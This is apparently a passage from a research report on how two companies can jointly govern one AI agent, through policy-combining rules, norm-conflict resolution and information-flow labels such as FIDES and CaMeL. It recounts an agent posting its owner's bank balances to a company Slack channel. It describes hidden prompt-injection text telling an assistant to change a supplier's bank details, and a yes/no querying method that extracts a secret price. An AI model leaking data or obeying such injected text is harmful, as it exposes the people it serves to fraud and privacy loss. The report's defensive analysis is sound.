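These objections apply most strongly to an agent that weighs interests in the middle of a conversation, and less to companies that choose the rules in advance, as businesses already do in contracts. Managers at Birch and Alder can take a week to decide who controls delivery dates, and the agent then only has to recognise when a question is about them.

Software is well suited to dépeçage for this reason. An administrator could list the issues, such as delivery dates, Alder's drawings and Birch's test reports, and name the company whose rules apply to each. The agent would look up the issue before acting and, if it wasn't on the list, ask both companies.

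Recognising the issue may still be difficult. *Which Rules Matter Now?* (Nguy, 2026) proposes software that compares a planned action with written policies and picks out those that may govern it, before any decision about whether the action is allowed. One action can fall under several policies. For example, if an Alder engineer asks for a drawing marked with the delivery date, the software should find the rules for both drawings and dates. Nguy presents this as a way to find the relevant rules, so the companies would still have to decide which one prevails.

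Other writers have begun to connect AI with choice of law or with conflicts between principals. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that developers face the problem of choosing which country's or region's laws an AI system should follow. It also notes that agency law sometimes requires an agent to ask its principal for clarification, which would be sensible when an issue is missing from the companies' list. *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* examines how the EU's existing rules apply to AI across borders, and *Forward to the Past* considers whether AI needs special rules. Both concern the choice between countries' laws, so choosing between two companies' policies would need further work. Reid and colleagues examine agents working across organisations but leave it to lawyers and regulators to extend legal doctrines.

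*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) is closer to the case of Alder and Birch. It describes two stakeholders who demand opposite actions from one AI agent, and suggests either committing to an order of priority beforehand or sending the conflict to a human reviewer. For a joint agent, the reviewer would need authority from both companies. A Birch manager could approve 14 March without Alder, but should not decide alone what happens to Alder's drawings.

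Even a careful list of which company's rules govern which issues can produce a result that neither company wants. Suppose Alder lets its engineers discuss faults frankly in the channel because it deletes everything after 30 days, while Birch keeps records for three years because its staff write cautiously. If Alder's rules govern what people may discuss and Birch's govern how long the agent keeps it, frank discussions of faults will be kept for three years. Each policy made sense as a whole, so the companies should check which rules depend on one another before dividing the issues between them.

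## Combining two sets of rules into one policy

Alder and Birch could apply both companies' rules to every request and merge the results, instead of dividing the issues between them. Access-control software, which determines who may open a file or run a program, has worked this way for more than twenty years. It uses a *combining rule*, a fixed procedure for turning several policies' verdicts on a request into one.

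### Four ways to merge a permit and a deny

The best-known combining rules are in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard language for writing access policies that software can check. OASIS, an industry standards body, considered situations much like Alder and Birch's, such as one where a person and the company that stores their data each set some of the rules about who may see it.

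Software that follows the standard checks an action in four steps:

1. One program stops the action before it happens and describes it as a request: who wants to do what, and to which file or system.
2. A second program evaluates each company's policy. The verdict is *permit*, *deny*, *not applicable* if the policy does not cover the request, or *indeterminate* if something goes wrong, such as missing data.
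3. The second program merges the verdicts, using the combining rule that the administrators chose.
4. The first program allows or blocks the action.

Suppose the request is to promise the Alder engineer a delivery on 14 March. Alder's policy permits this, and Birch's denies it because no manager has approved the date. The result depends on the combining rule:

- **Deny-overrides:** one deny is enough to refuse a request, so the result is deny.
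- **Permit-overrides:** one permit is enough to allow a request, so the result is permit.
- **First-applicable:** the first policy in the list that gives a permit or a deny decides. The result is permit if Alder's policy comes first and deny if Birch's does.
- **Only-one-applicable:** the rule gives an answer only when a single policy covers the request. Both policies cover this one, so the result is indeterminate.

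First-applicable has much the same flaw as OpenAI's later-message rule, because whoever orders the list decides which policy wins. Only-one-applicable could suit companies that have already divided the issues between them, since any overlap would be a mistake. It returns "indeterminate" when policies overlap, but software also returns that when a database is down, so nobody could tell an overlap from a technical fault by the result alone. OASIS removed only-one-applicable from a 2024 draft of version 4.0.

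In *A simple and expressive semantic framework for policy composition in access control*, Dantas, Bruns and Huth use "conflict" as a separate verdict, alongside grant, deny and unspecified. They designed their framework partly for policies written by different organisations. With a separate verdict, the agent could report a conflict to both companies and a fault to a technician.

A fault can disable a company's rule without anyone noticing. Suppose the system that records Birch managers' approvals is offline, so the software cannot evaluate Birch's ban. The table shows the outcome in this case, and includes two more XACML combining rules that always give a definite answer. Deny-unless-permit refuses a request unless some policy permits it, and permit-unless-deny allows a request unless some policy denies it.

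| Combining rule | Birch's policy denies | Birch's policy cannot be evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, Alder first | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, Birch first | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |

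Permit-unless-deny needs particular care. It protects Birch as well as deny-overrides does on an ordinary day, but during the outage it lets the agent promise 14 March. For security, OASIS advises refusing any request without an explicit permit, so an "indeterminate" result counts as a refusal.

### What a veto costs

Deny-overrides gives every company a veto. This is the cautious choice for secrets, because Birch's ban on revealing its minimum of 82 euros holds whatever Alder's policy permits. But fewer requests are allowed as more companies share the agent. If each company independently permits 90% of requests, three companies all permit only about 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and ten companies all permit about 35%.

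Real companies' refusals are unlikely to be independent. If the three companies all refuse the same requests, such as those for passwords, the combined policy allows 90% of requests. If no two companies refuse the same request, it allows only 70%.

Permit-overrides has the opposite problem. With the same three companies and independent verdicts, 99% of the requests that Birch refuses would go ahead, because at least one of the other two would permit them.

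After a deny, the agent can submit a different request, such as one to describe 14 March as unconfirmed, which Birch's policy may well permit. Birch can also attach an instruction to its deny for the software to ask a manager to approve the date. OASIS calls this an obligation. The engineer would then get an answer as soon as the manager replied.

The combining rule also determines which obligations take effect, because the software passes on an obligation only if the verdict it belongs to matches the final result. Under permit-overrides, a permit overrides Birch's deny, so the software drops Birch's obligation to ask a manager and the agent promises 14 March without asking one. OASIS defines no standard obligations, so Alder and Birch would also have to agree on what the software must do to "ask a manager".

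### Limiting each veto to a subject

A company may need a veto over some requests but not others. Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati developed an algebra for writing such arrangements precisely, first in *A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies* (2000), then at greater length in *An algebra for composing access control policies* (2002).

They treat a policy as the set of actions it permits, each consisting of a person or program, an object and an operation. Policies then combine like other sets:

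- **Addition, P + Q:** everything that either policy permits.
- **Conjunction, P & Q:** only what both permit.
- **Subtraction, P − Q:** what P permits, except for anything in Q.
- **Scoping, P^c:** the part of P that meets a condition c, such as "concerns delivery dates".
- **Overriding, o(P, Q, R):** (P − R) + (Q & R). This removes the part of P that is in R, then puts back whatever Q also permits there.

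In one of their examples, a hospital releases a document if any department with authority over it agrees, but releases laboratory tests only if the patient has also consented. Alder and Birch could use the same pattern. If A is Alder's policy, B is Birch's and c is the condition "concerns delivery dates", then o(A, B, A^c) lets the agent do whatever Alder permits, except that anything about delivery dates also needs Birch's permission. The companies could write a fuller policy in which each controls its own files and both must agree on anything joint.

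This reduces the number of requests that vetoes block. Suppose only a fifth of the three companies' requests need agreement from all three, and the rest need agreement from just one. About 87% of requests would be approved, compared with 73% when every company can veto every request.

However, the scope of each policy has to be set carefully. In the hospital, nobody may have access to experimental cancer treatments without approval from a clinical trials office. A separate policy covers the cancer register. Bonatti and colleagues prove that if the hospital forgot to limit this second policy to the register, the policy could permit access to treatments that the office had never approved. Similarly, if Alder controls everything in its own folder and somebody saves Birch's production schedule there, Alder's policy could allow the dates to be released without Birch's permission.

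Bonatti and colleagues also warn against simply merging the text of two policies. One policy may permit only what its rules allow, while another permits everything its rules don't forbid. If the two are merged, the second policy's default could expose files that the first was protecting. Two companies that paste their standing instructions into one prompt run a similar risk, because neither may have specified what should happen in cases its rules don't cover.

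The algebra avoids this by keeping the policies separate. It can include a policy that nobody else may read, as long as the policy's owner answers yes or no to each request. Birch could therefore keep its rules confidential, but its answers might still reveal secrets. OASIS warns that an adversary who can make unlimited requests may learn from which ones are permitted or denied. If Birch's policy lets the agent accept any offer of at least 82 euros, an Alder buyer could find that minimum by offering 80, 81 and then 82 euros.

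Backes, Dürmuth and Steinwandt proposed a similar algebra for privacy policies, intended partly for separate enterprises that work together.

### A conflict setting that can itself conflict

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a standard language for stating what people may, must and must not do with data and other content. *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, published by the web standards body W3C, lets a policy's author choose what happens when rules clash. The setting "perm" makes permissions override prohibitions, and "prohibit" does the reverse. The default setting, "invalid", cancels the whole policy if there is a clash.

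When software merges two policies, it also merges their conflict settings. If Alder chose "perm" and Birch chose "prohibit", the merged policy would contain both, and under W3C's rule any clash between a permission and a prohibition would then void the entire policy. A disagreement about delivery dates would cancel even the rules that the companies agreed on, including the ban on revealing either company's price limit. The agent would have to treat a void policy as forbidding everything, because otherwise it could tell Alder about the 82 euros.

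The companies therefore have to agree on one setting before they merge anything. This requires much less agreement than a complete joint policy, but software cannot make the choice for them.

### Why a veto cannot settle a clash of duties

Permits and denials cover what an agent may do, whereas a duty is something it must do and can breach by doing nothing.

On day 31, Alder requires the agent to delete the shared project files and Birch requires it to keep them. Deny-overrides blocks a request to delete the files, because Birch's policy denies it, and also blocks a request to keep them for another day, because Alder's policy denies that. The agent may then neither delete the files nor keep them. In practice the files stay where they are, as Birch requires, but only because keeping them takes no action. Permit-overrides is no better, since each request is permitted by one of the policies,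 so it allows both and leaves the agent to choose.

The companies' rules conflict because they apply to the same copy of the data. There is usually no real conflict if each company has its own copy, as with ordinary messages in Slack Connect.

XACML's obligations do not solve this problem either, because the software returns them only with its answer to a request. Nothing happens on day 31 unless some program sends a request that day. If one does and Birch's deny prevails, the software drops any obligation attached to Alder's permit.

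ODRL can express a duty and a consequence for failing to perform it. One of W3C's examples is an agreement to delete a document, with a payment of 10 euros to a charity if the person does not. The person still has to delete the document after paying. Alder and Birch could set a payment for breaking the 30-day rule in the same way, but Birch would still have to delete the files unless Alder released it from the duty. The "perm" and "prohibit" settings cannot resolve a conflict between two duties, because they only rank permissions against prohibitions.

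### Detecting a clash and choosing a rule

In multi-agent systems, many programs act under common rules, which researchers call norms. *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, by Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, defines a conflict as an action that is prohibited and also either obligatory or permitted. Their software finds conflicts by checking whether two norms can apply to the same case.

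For the project files, that check would locate the conflict fairly exactly. Alder's rule covers project data more than 30 days old, and Birch's covers records less than three years old. The rules conflict when a file is both project data and a record, and is between 30 days and three years old. The agent can obey both rules as written for all other files.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) lists three maxims that such systems commonly use to pick a winner. Lawyers know them by their Latin names:

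- ***Lex superior*:** the norm from the higher authority wins.
- ***Lex posterior*:** the more recent norm wins.
- ***Lex specialis*:** the more specific norm wins.

Neither Alder nor Birch has authority over the other, so the first maxim does not apply. The second favours whichever company edited its policy last, as OpenAI's later-message rule does.

Specificity looks more promising because it does not depend on rank or date. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) describes a case from table manners in which a general norm about how to eat gives way to a specific one for asparagus. The exception is easy to recognise even though nobody knows who made either norm or when. On this approach, Birch's ban on unapproved promises is an exception to Alder's broader order to answer delivery questions.

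Alder could respond by writing an even narrower instruction, such as "promise our engineers the scheduled date even if no manager has approved it". *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) treats a later, narrower obligation as an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition. Under the same rules, however, Birch could override the obligation completely by repeating its ban. These rules make sense for a person revising their own instructions, since a later or narrower statement probably shows what they now want, but Alder's narrower instruction is no evidence that Birch has changed its mind.

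Specificity can't decide between the retention rules, because neither the project data nor Birch's records are a subset of the other. Some project data, such as Alder's early sketches, may not be records that Birch needs, and some of Birch's records concern other projects.

*Policy-Adaptable Methods* also mentions weighting norms by the reputation of whoever imposed them. That would amount to ranking the companies, and the lower-ranked one would probably have little reason to accept it.

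If no maxim works, the companies can narrow one rule so it no longer covers the overlap. For example, Birch might limit its three-year rule to order confirmations and test reports. Software can calculate the smallest change that would remove a clash, but not which company should make it.

The remaining option is to ask people authorised by both companies to decide. They would need a deadline and an interim rule, because the files will still exist while they deliberate. One compromise would be to lock the files so that neither company's staff nor the agent can open them until they decide. This would preserve Birch's evidence and make Alder's drawings harder to steal, but keeping the files would still breach Alder's rule.

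### Turning prose into rules that software can check

Everything so far assumes that software can read the companies' policies. Standing instructions are prose, and somebody has to translate them. Birch's instruction is short: "Do not promise a delivery date without a manager's approval." An engineer might turn it into this rule:

*Deny if the message contains a delivery date and the approval field is empty.*

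This is easy to check, but it omits the word "promise". It would block "The schedule shows 14 March, which Birch has not confirmed", even though Birch may be happy for the agent to send that. A rule that blocks only promises would be closer to what Birch meant, but a program, probably a language model, would then have to decide which sentences are promises. Alder's rule is also incomplete, because it does not specify whether the 30 days start when a file is created or when the project ends, or whether backups count.

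Language models can do much of the work of translating written policies into code. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool built at Apple that turns written access policies into Rego, a widely used policy language. The tool identifies sentences that state a policy, extracts their parts, writes the code and generates tests for it. The code compiled for 95.3% of the policies the tool accepted, meaning it was valid enough to run. It passed 98.9% of negative tests, which check that it refuses what it should, but only 82.2% of positive tests, which check that it allows what it should.

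The tool therefore errs mostly towards refusing too much. This is safer for secrets, but it means that vetoes block more legitimate requests. If the translations of Alder's and Birch's policies each wrongly refused 18% of legitimate requests, and their errors were independent, deny-overrides would let through only about 67% of the requests that both companies meant to permit. Refusing too much also makes the negative tests easier to pass, since code that refused everything would pass all of them. And because the tool writes its own tests, it may misread a sentence the same way in both the code and the tests, so the faulty code would pass.

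*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that interpreting the original prose and checking that it is complete are now harder than writing the code.

Some ways of measuring accuracy miss such errors. *LMN* (2025), a translation tool built on the old model GPT-3.5, relied on scores that measure how closely one text resembles another. Those scores would rate "the agent may promise a date" as very close to "the agent may not promise a date". Requiring an exact match with one expert's version causes the opposite error, because it marks a correct rule wrong if the wording differs.

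*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) checks the meaning instead. Its system translates each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call compares that sentence with the original. Five simpler checks look for errors that the model would miss, such as a duty recorded only as group membership. A person then reviews any rule that fails. To compare their system with others, the researchers judged the output for 714 sentences without knowing which method had produced it. The system runs on a company's own computers with downloadable models, so Birch would not have to send its confidential policy to an outside vendor.

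*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tests translation in the other direction, using 587 policies for Amazon's cloud service. A model explains a policy in prose, then a model in a fresh conversation rebuilds the policy from that explanation alone. Software checks mathematically whether the two versions permit the same things. This is a demanding test of understanding, but companies' prose is likely to be vaguer than a model's explanation of working code.

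These studies concern sentences about who may access what. Instructions such as "answer fully" and "do not reveal that we are eager to sell" are much harder to express as rules, so the agent would still need some of its instructions in prose. The companies should also keep the original wording of the rules they translate. W3C advises people who write a licence or regulation in ODRL to link to the original text, because the machine-readable version cannot replace it in court.

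Even an imperfect translation could be useful before the agent starts work. Once both policies are in code, software can compare them and list the requests on which they differ. A Birch manager and an Alder manager could then review the list together, correct the mistranslations and decide what to do about the real conflicts.

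## Keeping each organisation's information separate

Access rules determine whether an agent may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes this problem: once Alder may read Birch's data, Birch can't control who Alder shares it with. The problem matters more for a joint agent because it constantly writes new text, such as summaries and price proposals, from both companies' files. Telling the model to keep secrets only partly solves this, since even Claude-Sonnet-5 leaked more as its conversations on Muses-Bench grew longer. Alder and Birch could instead keep some information away from the model, or use software that tracks where the information goes.

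### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms have long had a similar problem. An analyst who advises one oil company learns its plans and should not then advise a competitor. Firms separate such work with an internal barrier called a Chinese Wall. In 1989, the London Stock Exchange's requirements for these barriers had the force of law. That year, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned the practice into rules that a computer could enforce.

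They group files by company, then put competing companies into a *conflict of interest class*. A new analyst may start with any company's files. After that, two rules apply:

- **Reading:** the analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a class in which they have opened nothing.
- **Writing:** the analyst may write to a company's files only if the reading rule allows access to them and the analyst cannot read any other company's confidential files.

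The second rule prevents leaks through a third party. Suppose one analyst works for Oil Company A and a bank, and another works for Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copied Oil Company A's plans into the bank's folder, the second analyst could read them there.

Alder and Birch have opposing interests in the price, so their price files would belong in the same class even though the companies are not competitors. An agent that opened Birch's minimum of 82 euros could then never open Alder's budget of 100, so it could not work out whether a deal was possible. Working that out is one of the main reasons to have a joint agent. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class. Alder and Birch would therefore need two agents, one for each company.

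The writing rule is even stricter. Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that it lets a user write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's version relaxes the rule and adds new walls as information spreads.

Brewer and Nash let disguised information move freely so that analysts can compare companies in general terms. They assume the disguise works and set aside the problem of people guessing whose data it is. That assumption may be reasonable for an average over fifty oil companies, but it fails in a channel with one supplier, where everyone would know who "a supplier that would accept 82 euros" was.

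### Labels that stay with the data

Myers and Liskov instead let a program read data from people who distrust one another, but restrict where the results can go. Each piece of data has an *information label* that records who owns it and who may read it. If a program combines data from several owners, the result keeps each owner's list of readers, and only those on every list may read it.

In their notation, the owner comes before the colon and the permitted readers after it:

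- Birch's minimum of 82 euros: {Birch: Birch}
- Alder's budget of 100 euros: {Alder: Alder}
- "A deal is possible": {Birch: Birch; Alder: Alder}

The last item is a sentence the agent derived from both prices, so both owners' lists of permitted readers apply to it. No reader is on both lists, so nobody may read the sentence, even though it contains neither price.

An owner can release data by adding readers to its own list, but it cannot change anyone else's list. Suppose Birch adds Alder to its list for the sentence. Birch's list is now {Birch, Alder} and Alder's is still {Alder}, so only Alder may read the sentence. Birch can read it only after Alder adds Birch to its own list. Neither company would want to go first, so the software should collect both approvals before it changes either list.

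Releasing the sentence does not release the prices, because the program puts the new label on a copy of the result and leaves the labels on the original data unchanged. In Myers and Liskov's example of a medical study, a software supplier lets researchers read the results of an analysis but keeps its own statistical database private.

The companies also have to decide which program to trust with both figures. In another example, a bank needs to update its total assets when a customer deposits money, but neither the bank nor the customer wants the other to control its data. A small program called a totaller acts with the authority of both. Myers and Liskov suggest that it could be a certified standard component, which the customer might trust more than the rest of the bank's software.

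Alder and Birch could use a similar program to compare their prices. It would read the two figures and return only "yes" or "no", so the language model would never see either figure and no buyer could get it to reveal them. The program would be a few lines of code, which the companies could check much more thoroughly than a model.

### What repeated answers give away

Even from one "yes", Birch learns that Alder would pay at least 82 euros, and Alder learns that Birch would accept 100 or less. If Alder can change its figure and ask again, it can learn much more.

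Suppose both companies know that the price is a whole number of euros from 1 to 128. Alder enters a series of false budgets, each chosen to halve the number of possible prices remaining.

| Budget Alder enters | Is a deal possible? | Birch's minimum must be |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | No | 65 to 128 |
| 96 | Yes | 65 to 96 |
| 80 | No | 81 to 96 |
| 88 | Yes | 81 to 88 |
| 84 | Yes | 81 to 84 |
| 82 | Yes | 81 or 82 |
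| 81 | No | 82 |

Seven yes-or-no answers are always enough to identify Birch's minimum among 128 possible prices, because 2⁷ is 128. Doubling the range to 256 prices would add only one question. Birch could approve each answer separately, thinking it harmless, and still reveal its exact minimum.

An approval should therefore limit the number of answers as well as their type. This method leaves Alder with 64 possible prices after one answer and 16 after three. The companies could fix their figures before the comparison, allow one comparison per negotiation and require new approval from both for another. The limit would have to cover every answer that depends on Birch's minimum. Otherwise, Alder could get around it by asking whether Birch would accept 90 euros with early payment, or 85 for a larger order.

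### Tracking labels outside the model

In October 2026, a personal agent posted its owner's bank balances in his company's Slack. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) recounts the incident, drawing on the account that the owner, software executive Shane Mac, gave in Business Insider. Mac had set up a "CFO" agent with read-only access to his personal accounts to write a monthly report on them. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted the report, which included his savings and his biggest expenses of the month, in a company channel called "Exec-team". His head of product assumed that he had meant to post the company's balance.

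The agent leaked Mac's bank data to Slack without anyone attacking it. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, which gave all of them access because they shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) identifies the product as Grok Bot and reports that the agents shared one cloud computer. Read-only access stopped the agent from moving Mac's money, but it did not limit where the agent could send what it had read. Software could have blocked the message by labelling the bank data as readable only by Mac and checking that label against the channel's members.

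Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system at Microsoft that makes this comparison. Their system, FIDES, works in four steps:

1. When a tool returns data, software labels it with who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source.
2. If the data is more restricted than the conversation so far, the software can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name.
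3. The model can use the name in a request, such as "send variable 3 to the manager". It can also have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about the contents.
4. Before a tool runs, the software checks the labels. It can block a message if any recipient may not read the data, or block an important action if untrusted text influenced it.

Variables are necessary because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context a model used. FIDES therefore gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the context. If an agent had both prices, 82 and 100, in its context, nobody would be allowed to read anything it wrote, so it could not even tell the Alder engineer about 14 March. If the prices stay in variables, the agent can still discuss deliveries.

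The trust labels protect against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Heaton describes phishing e-mails containing text that is invisible to people but readable by an AI assistant. In one, the hidden text told the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's bank details. An agent in a channel between a manufacturer and its supplier would be an obvious target. FIDES could let the agent summarise such an e-mail while blocking it from changing the bank details.

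Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks that hide instructions in data. On GPT-4o, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. With the checks, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there were no attacks.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
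|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The checks made the ordinary agent much less useful, except on travel tasks. Once it had read one untrusted message, the software blocked many of its later actions. FIDES recovered part of the loss, but it still completed only about half as many Slack tasks as an unprotected agent. Some of its failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger model at the time, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, and current models would probably do better. Other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

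These results mostly measure protection against hidden instructions. FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so the tests provide less evidence of how useful an agent would be while guarding two companies' secrets.

Alder and Birch would also have to change one default in FIDES, which checks labels before the agent uses a tool but not before it replies to the user. A reply in a shared channel can leak a secret, so the software should treat it like any other outgoing message, which Costa and colleagues' design allows.

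FIDES also does not stop people from inferring secret information from an agent's actions. Suppose the agent asks a Birch manager to approve a discount only when Alder's budget is below 90 euros. A manager who has noticed this pattern will know the budget is below 90 euros even if the request does not mention it. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect leaks, because that would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret. They do let administrators treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text, since it carries only one bit of information. To keep the price secret, the software would also have to count the bits revealed.

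### CaMeL and later designs

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also tracks information outside the model. *APPA* (2026) describes it as using separate models to control the agent and to read untrusted data. An e-mail from outside might then change the content of a summary, but it should not be able to determine the agent's next action.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and presents a comparable agent that runs on formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to follow its specification. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, some kinds of task were possible only if the researchers relaxed the defences. Their design requires the programmer to state each such exception explicitly. This would suit Alder and Birch, who could review the exceptions before the agent started work.

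*APPA* focuses on what happens after the software blocks something. It checks actions before they take effect and incoming data before it reaches the model. When a check fails, it searches policy changes registered in advance for a permitted way to continue. If Birch had registered a manager's approval as a way to release delivery dates, the agent could ask for that approval instead of stopping.

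### Secrets in the standing instructions

Costa and colleagues assume by default that an agent's standing instructions are public. If Birch wrote "never accept less than 82 euros" in them, FIDES would let the agent repeat the sentence to Alder. Developers can choose a stricter label, but because the instructions are always in the model's context, only Birch could then read anything the agent wrote, and the agent would be useless to Alder.

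Birch can avoid the problem by moving the figure from its instructions into the comparison program. The instruction would become "run the price check before agreeing to a price", which Alder may read.

Other instructions are harder to separate from the secrets they protect. If Birch tells the agent not to reveal that Birch is eager to sell, anyone who reads the instruction will learn that it is. Birch would do better to tell only its own negotiators and keep this from a joint agent. Alder also has good reason to object to secret instructions, since it could not tell whether Birch had told their joint agent to favour Birch. The companies could agree that both may read every instruction about how the agent behaves, while each keeps its figures and files private.

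### Who writes the labels

All these systems depend on accurate labels. A model can read each item and judge whether it is secret, or software can label it by its source.

In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues tested the first method on meetings in which three people discuss some public information and a secret about a fourth person. The fourth person then joins, and an AI system has to write a summary that includes the public information but not the secret. A single GPT-4o agent leaked the secret in 23.0% of cases and left out public information in 12.0%. When the researchers had it reason step by step, it leaked the secret in 2.0% of cases but left out public information in 32.5%.

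One experiment divided the work of summarising a meeting among three agents. The first listed what had happened, the second sorted the list into private and public items, and the third wrote the summary from the public items alone, without seeing the transcript. On GPT-4o, this system still leaked the secret in 15.0% of cases. The third agent could leak only what it received, so an earlier agent must have let the secret through. With Llama-3.1-70B, a two-agent version leaked in 0.5% of cases but omitted public information in 47.0%. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably sort more accurately, but any private item wrongly sorted as public could still end up in the summary.

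*AIM* (2026), a system for sharing memory among several users and agents, also classifies information automatically and then enforces those classifications in the index it searches. Such software would enforce incorrect classifications just as strictly.

Labelling by source avoids these judgements. For example, FIDES can take the permitted readers of an e-mail from its sender and recipients. Software could similarly label everything from Birch's order system as Birch's. The method still fails if an employee saves a file in the wrong place, and it restricts a lunch menu from Birch's private folder as tightly as Birch's minimum price. The excess restriction is probably acceptable for Alder and Birch, as they can release harmless items later.

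### Memory with several readers

An agent's saved notes need labels too. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current systems for teams of agents either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which stops the agents from learning from one another.

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed a system at Accenture that falls between these extremes. It has a private store for each user and a shared store. Every note carries a permanent record of when the system made it, which agents contributed and which files or tools they used. Before an agent uses a note to help someone, the software checks that:

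- the person may currently use every agent that contributed to the note; and
- the agent may currently use every source behind it.

The software repeats these checks each time, so permissions can change. If Alder withdraws an agent's access to its drawings, the agent also loses access to the notes that it or other agents made from them.

In one experiment by Rezazadeh and colleagues, five users asked questions about news articles, and half of the questions overlapped. Sharing memory cut searches and other calls by up to 61%, with accuracy above 90%. But every user could see everything, so the figure does not show how much sharing would reduce calls under restrictions. Sharing also reduced calls in a second test, where four business roles had different permissions. In a third, the researchers granted and withdrew permissions over time, and users reached only the agents and sources they were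 allowed to use. The researchers did not report how often secrets leaked through the notes themselves, and they acknowledge that the system's language models can occasionally breach its policies.

A joint agent would make the two checks largely ineffective. Alder's engineer is allowed to use the agent, and the agent is allowed to use Birch's files, so a note made for the engineer from Birch's files would pass both checks. The companies would need either separate agents behind the joint one, each with access to one company's files, or an additional rule about which people may see which sources.

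In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), access to an agent's notes depends on who is in the conversation. The software labels each note with its audience, meaning everyone who was present when the agent recorded it. It loads a note into the model's context only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience. If it cannot identify somebody, it loads only public notes.

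If the agent learns of a faulty machine in a private chat with a Birch manager, it cannot use that information in the shared channel or in a chat with Alder. When the Alder engineer later messages it privately, it can use what both companies discussed in the shared channel. An agent with a separate memory for each conversation, like Claude Tag in a channel shared with another company, would not remember that discussion in the private chat.

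Liu tested the method on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. No forbidden note entered any of 200,000 contexts, whereas an ordinary search that ignored who was present put forbidden notes in 82% of its contexts. The design guarantees this result if the software identifies everyone correctly and applies the check every time. The more informative finding is that Liu's system also found considerably more of the relevant notes that people were entitled to than the ordinary search did, because forbidden notes no longer took up places among the five results.

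Liu's system therefore avoided the trade-off between secrecy and usefulness seen in *GateMem*, although its secrecy result concerns what entered the model's context, not what the agent told people.

Liu's agent has one owner, who belongs to every audience and may read every note. If Alder and Birch both owned a joint agent, each could read the other's private conversations with it. If Birch were the only owner, it could read Alder's. The companies would have to remove the owner's right to read everything and give each company its own list of readers, as Myers and Liskov do.

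### What carries over to the next project

Suppose Birch also supplies a competitor of Alder's. In spring, Birch's agent works from Alder's drawings for a new machine, and in summer it starts a project with the competitor. The Chinese Wall suits this case well because the two customers compete and nobody needs to combine their files.

Brewer and Nash restrict people rather than programs, because otherwise an analyst could read two competitors' files by opening them in different programs. An analyst also cannot forget the first company's plans on request. Language models work from their context, so Birch can start the second project with the same model and an empty memory. This is much cheaper than hiring another analyst, and should be equally safe if nobody has trained the model on Alder's data and the new agent cannot search the old files.

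Starting with an empty memory also means losing useful lessons. The agent may have learned that Birch's test reports need two signatures, which would help with any customer. It may also have learned that Birch rejects offers below about 80 euros, which looks like a general lesson but nearly reveals Birch's minimum price. Somebody at Birch should review notes before they move to another customer's project.

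When a note draws on several conversations, Liu's software can split it into one version for each audience, restrict it to the people who belong to all the audiences, or refuse to create it. An authorised person can release a note to more people, but that permission does not extend to later notes based on it. If a joint agent has no common owner, nobody would be allowed to read a summary of one private chat with Alder and another with Birch, so there would be little point in keeping it.

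Labelling only the note may not be enough, because somebody could mark a summary as shared without noticing that it came from a private file. *MAP-Graph* (2026) records each note's sources, and their sources in turn, so that software can check them for restrictions.

People also need some control over what an agent has learned from them. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) recommends asking for consent before sharing a user's experience and letting users inspect and delete what the system has learned. It warns that low leakage in its tests does not justify using shared memory without access control and a privacy review.

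Records of sources would help with Alder's 30-day rule. In Liu's system, if someone revokes a source, the agent can no longer use that source or any note derived from it. Alder could revoke its drawings on day 31, and the agent would stop using summaries of them too. But Liu's guarantee does not cover physical deletion, which Alder's rule requires. The software would have to use the same records to find and erase every copy and summary, including any that Birch wants to keep for three years.

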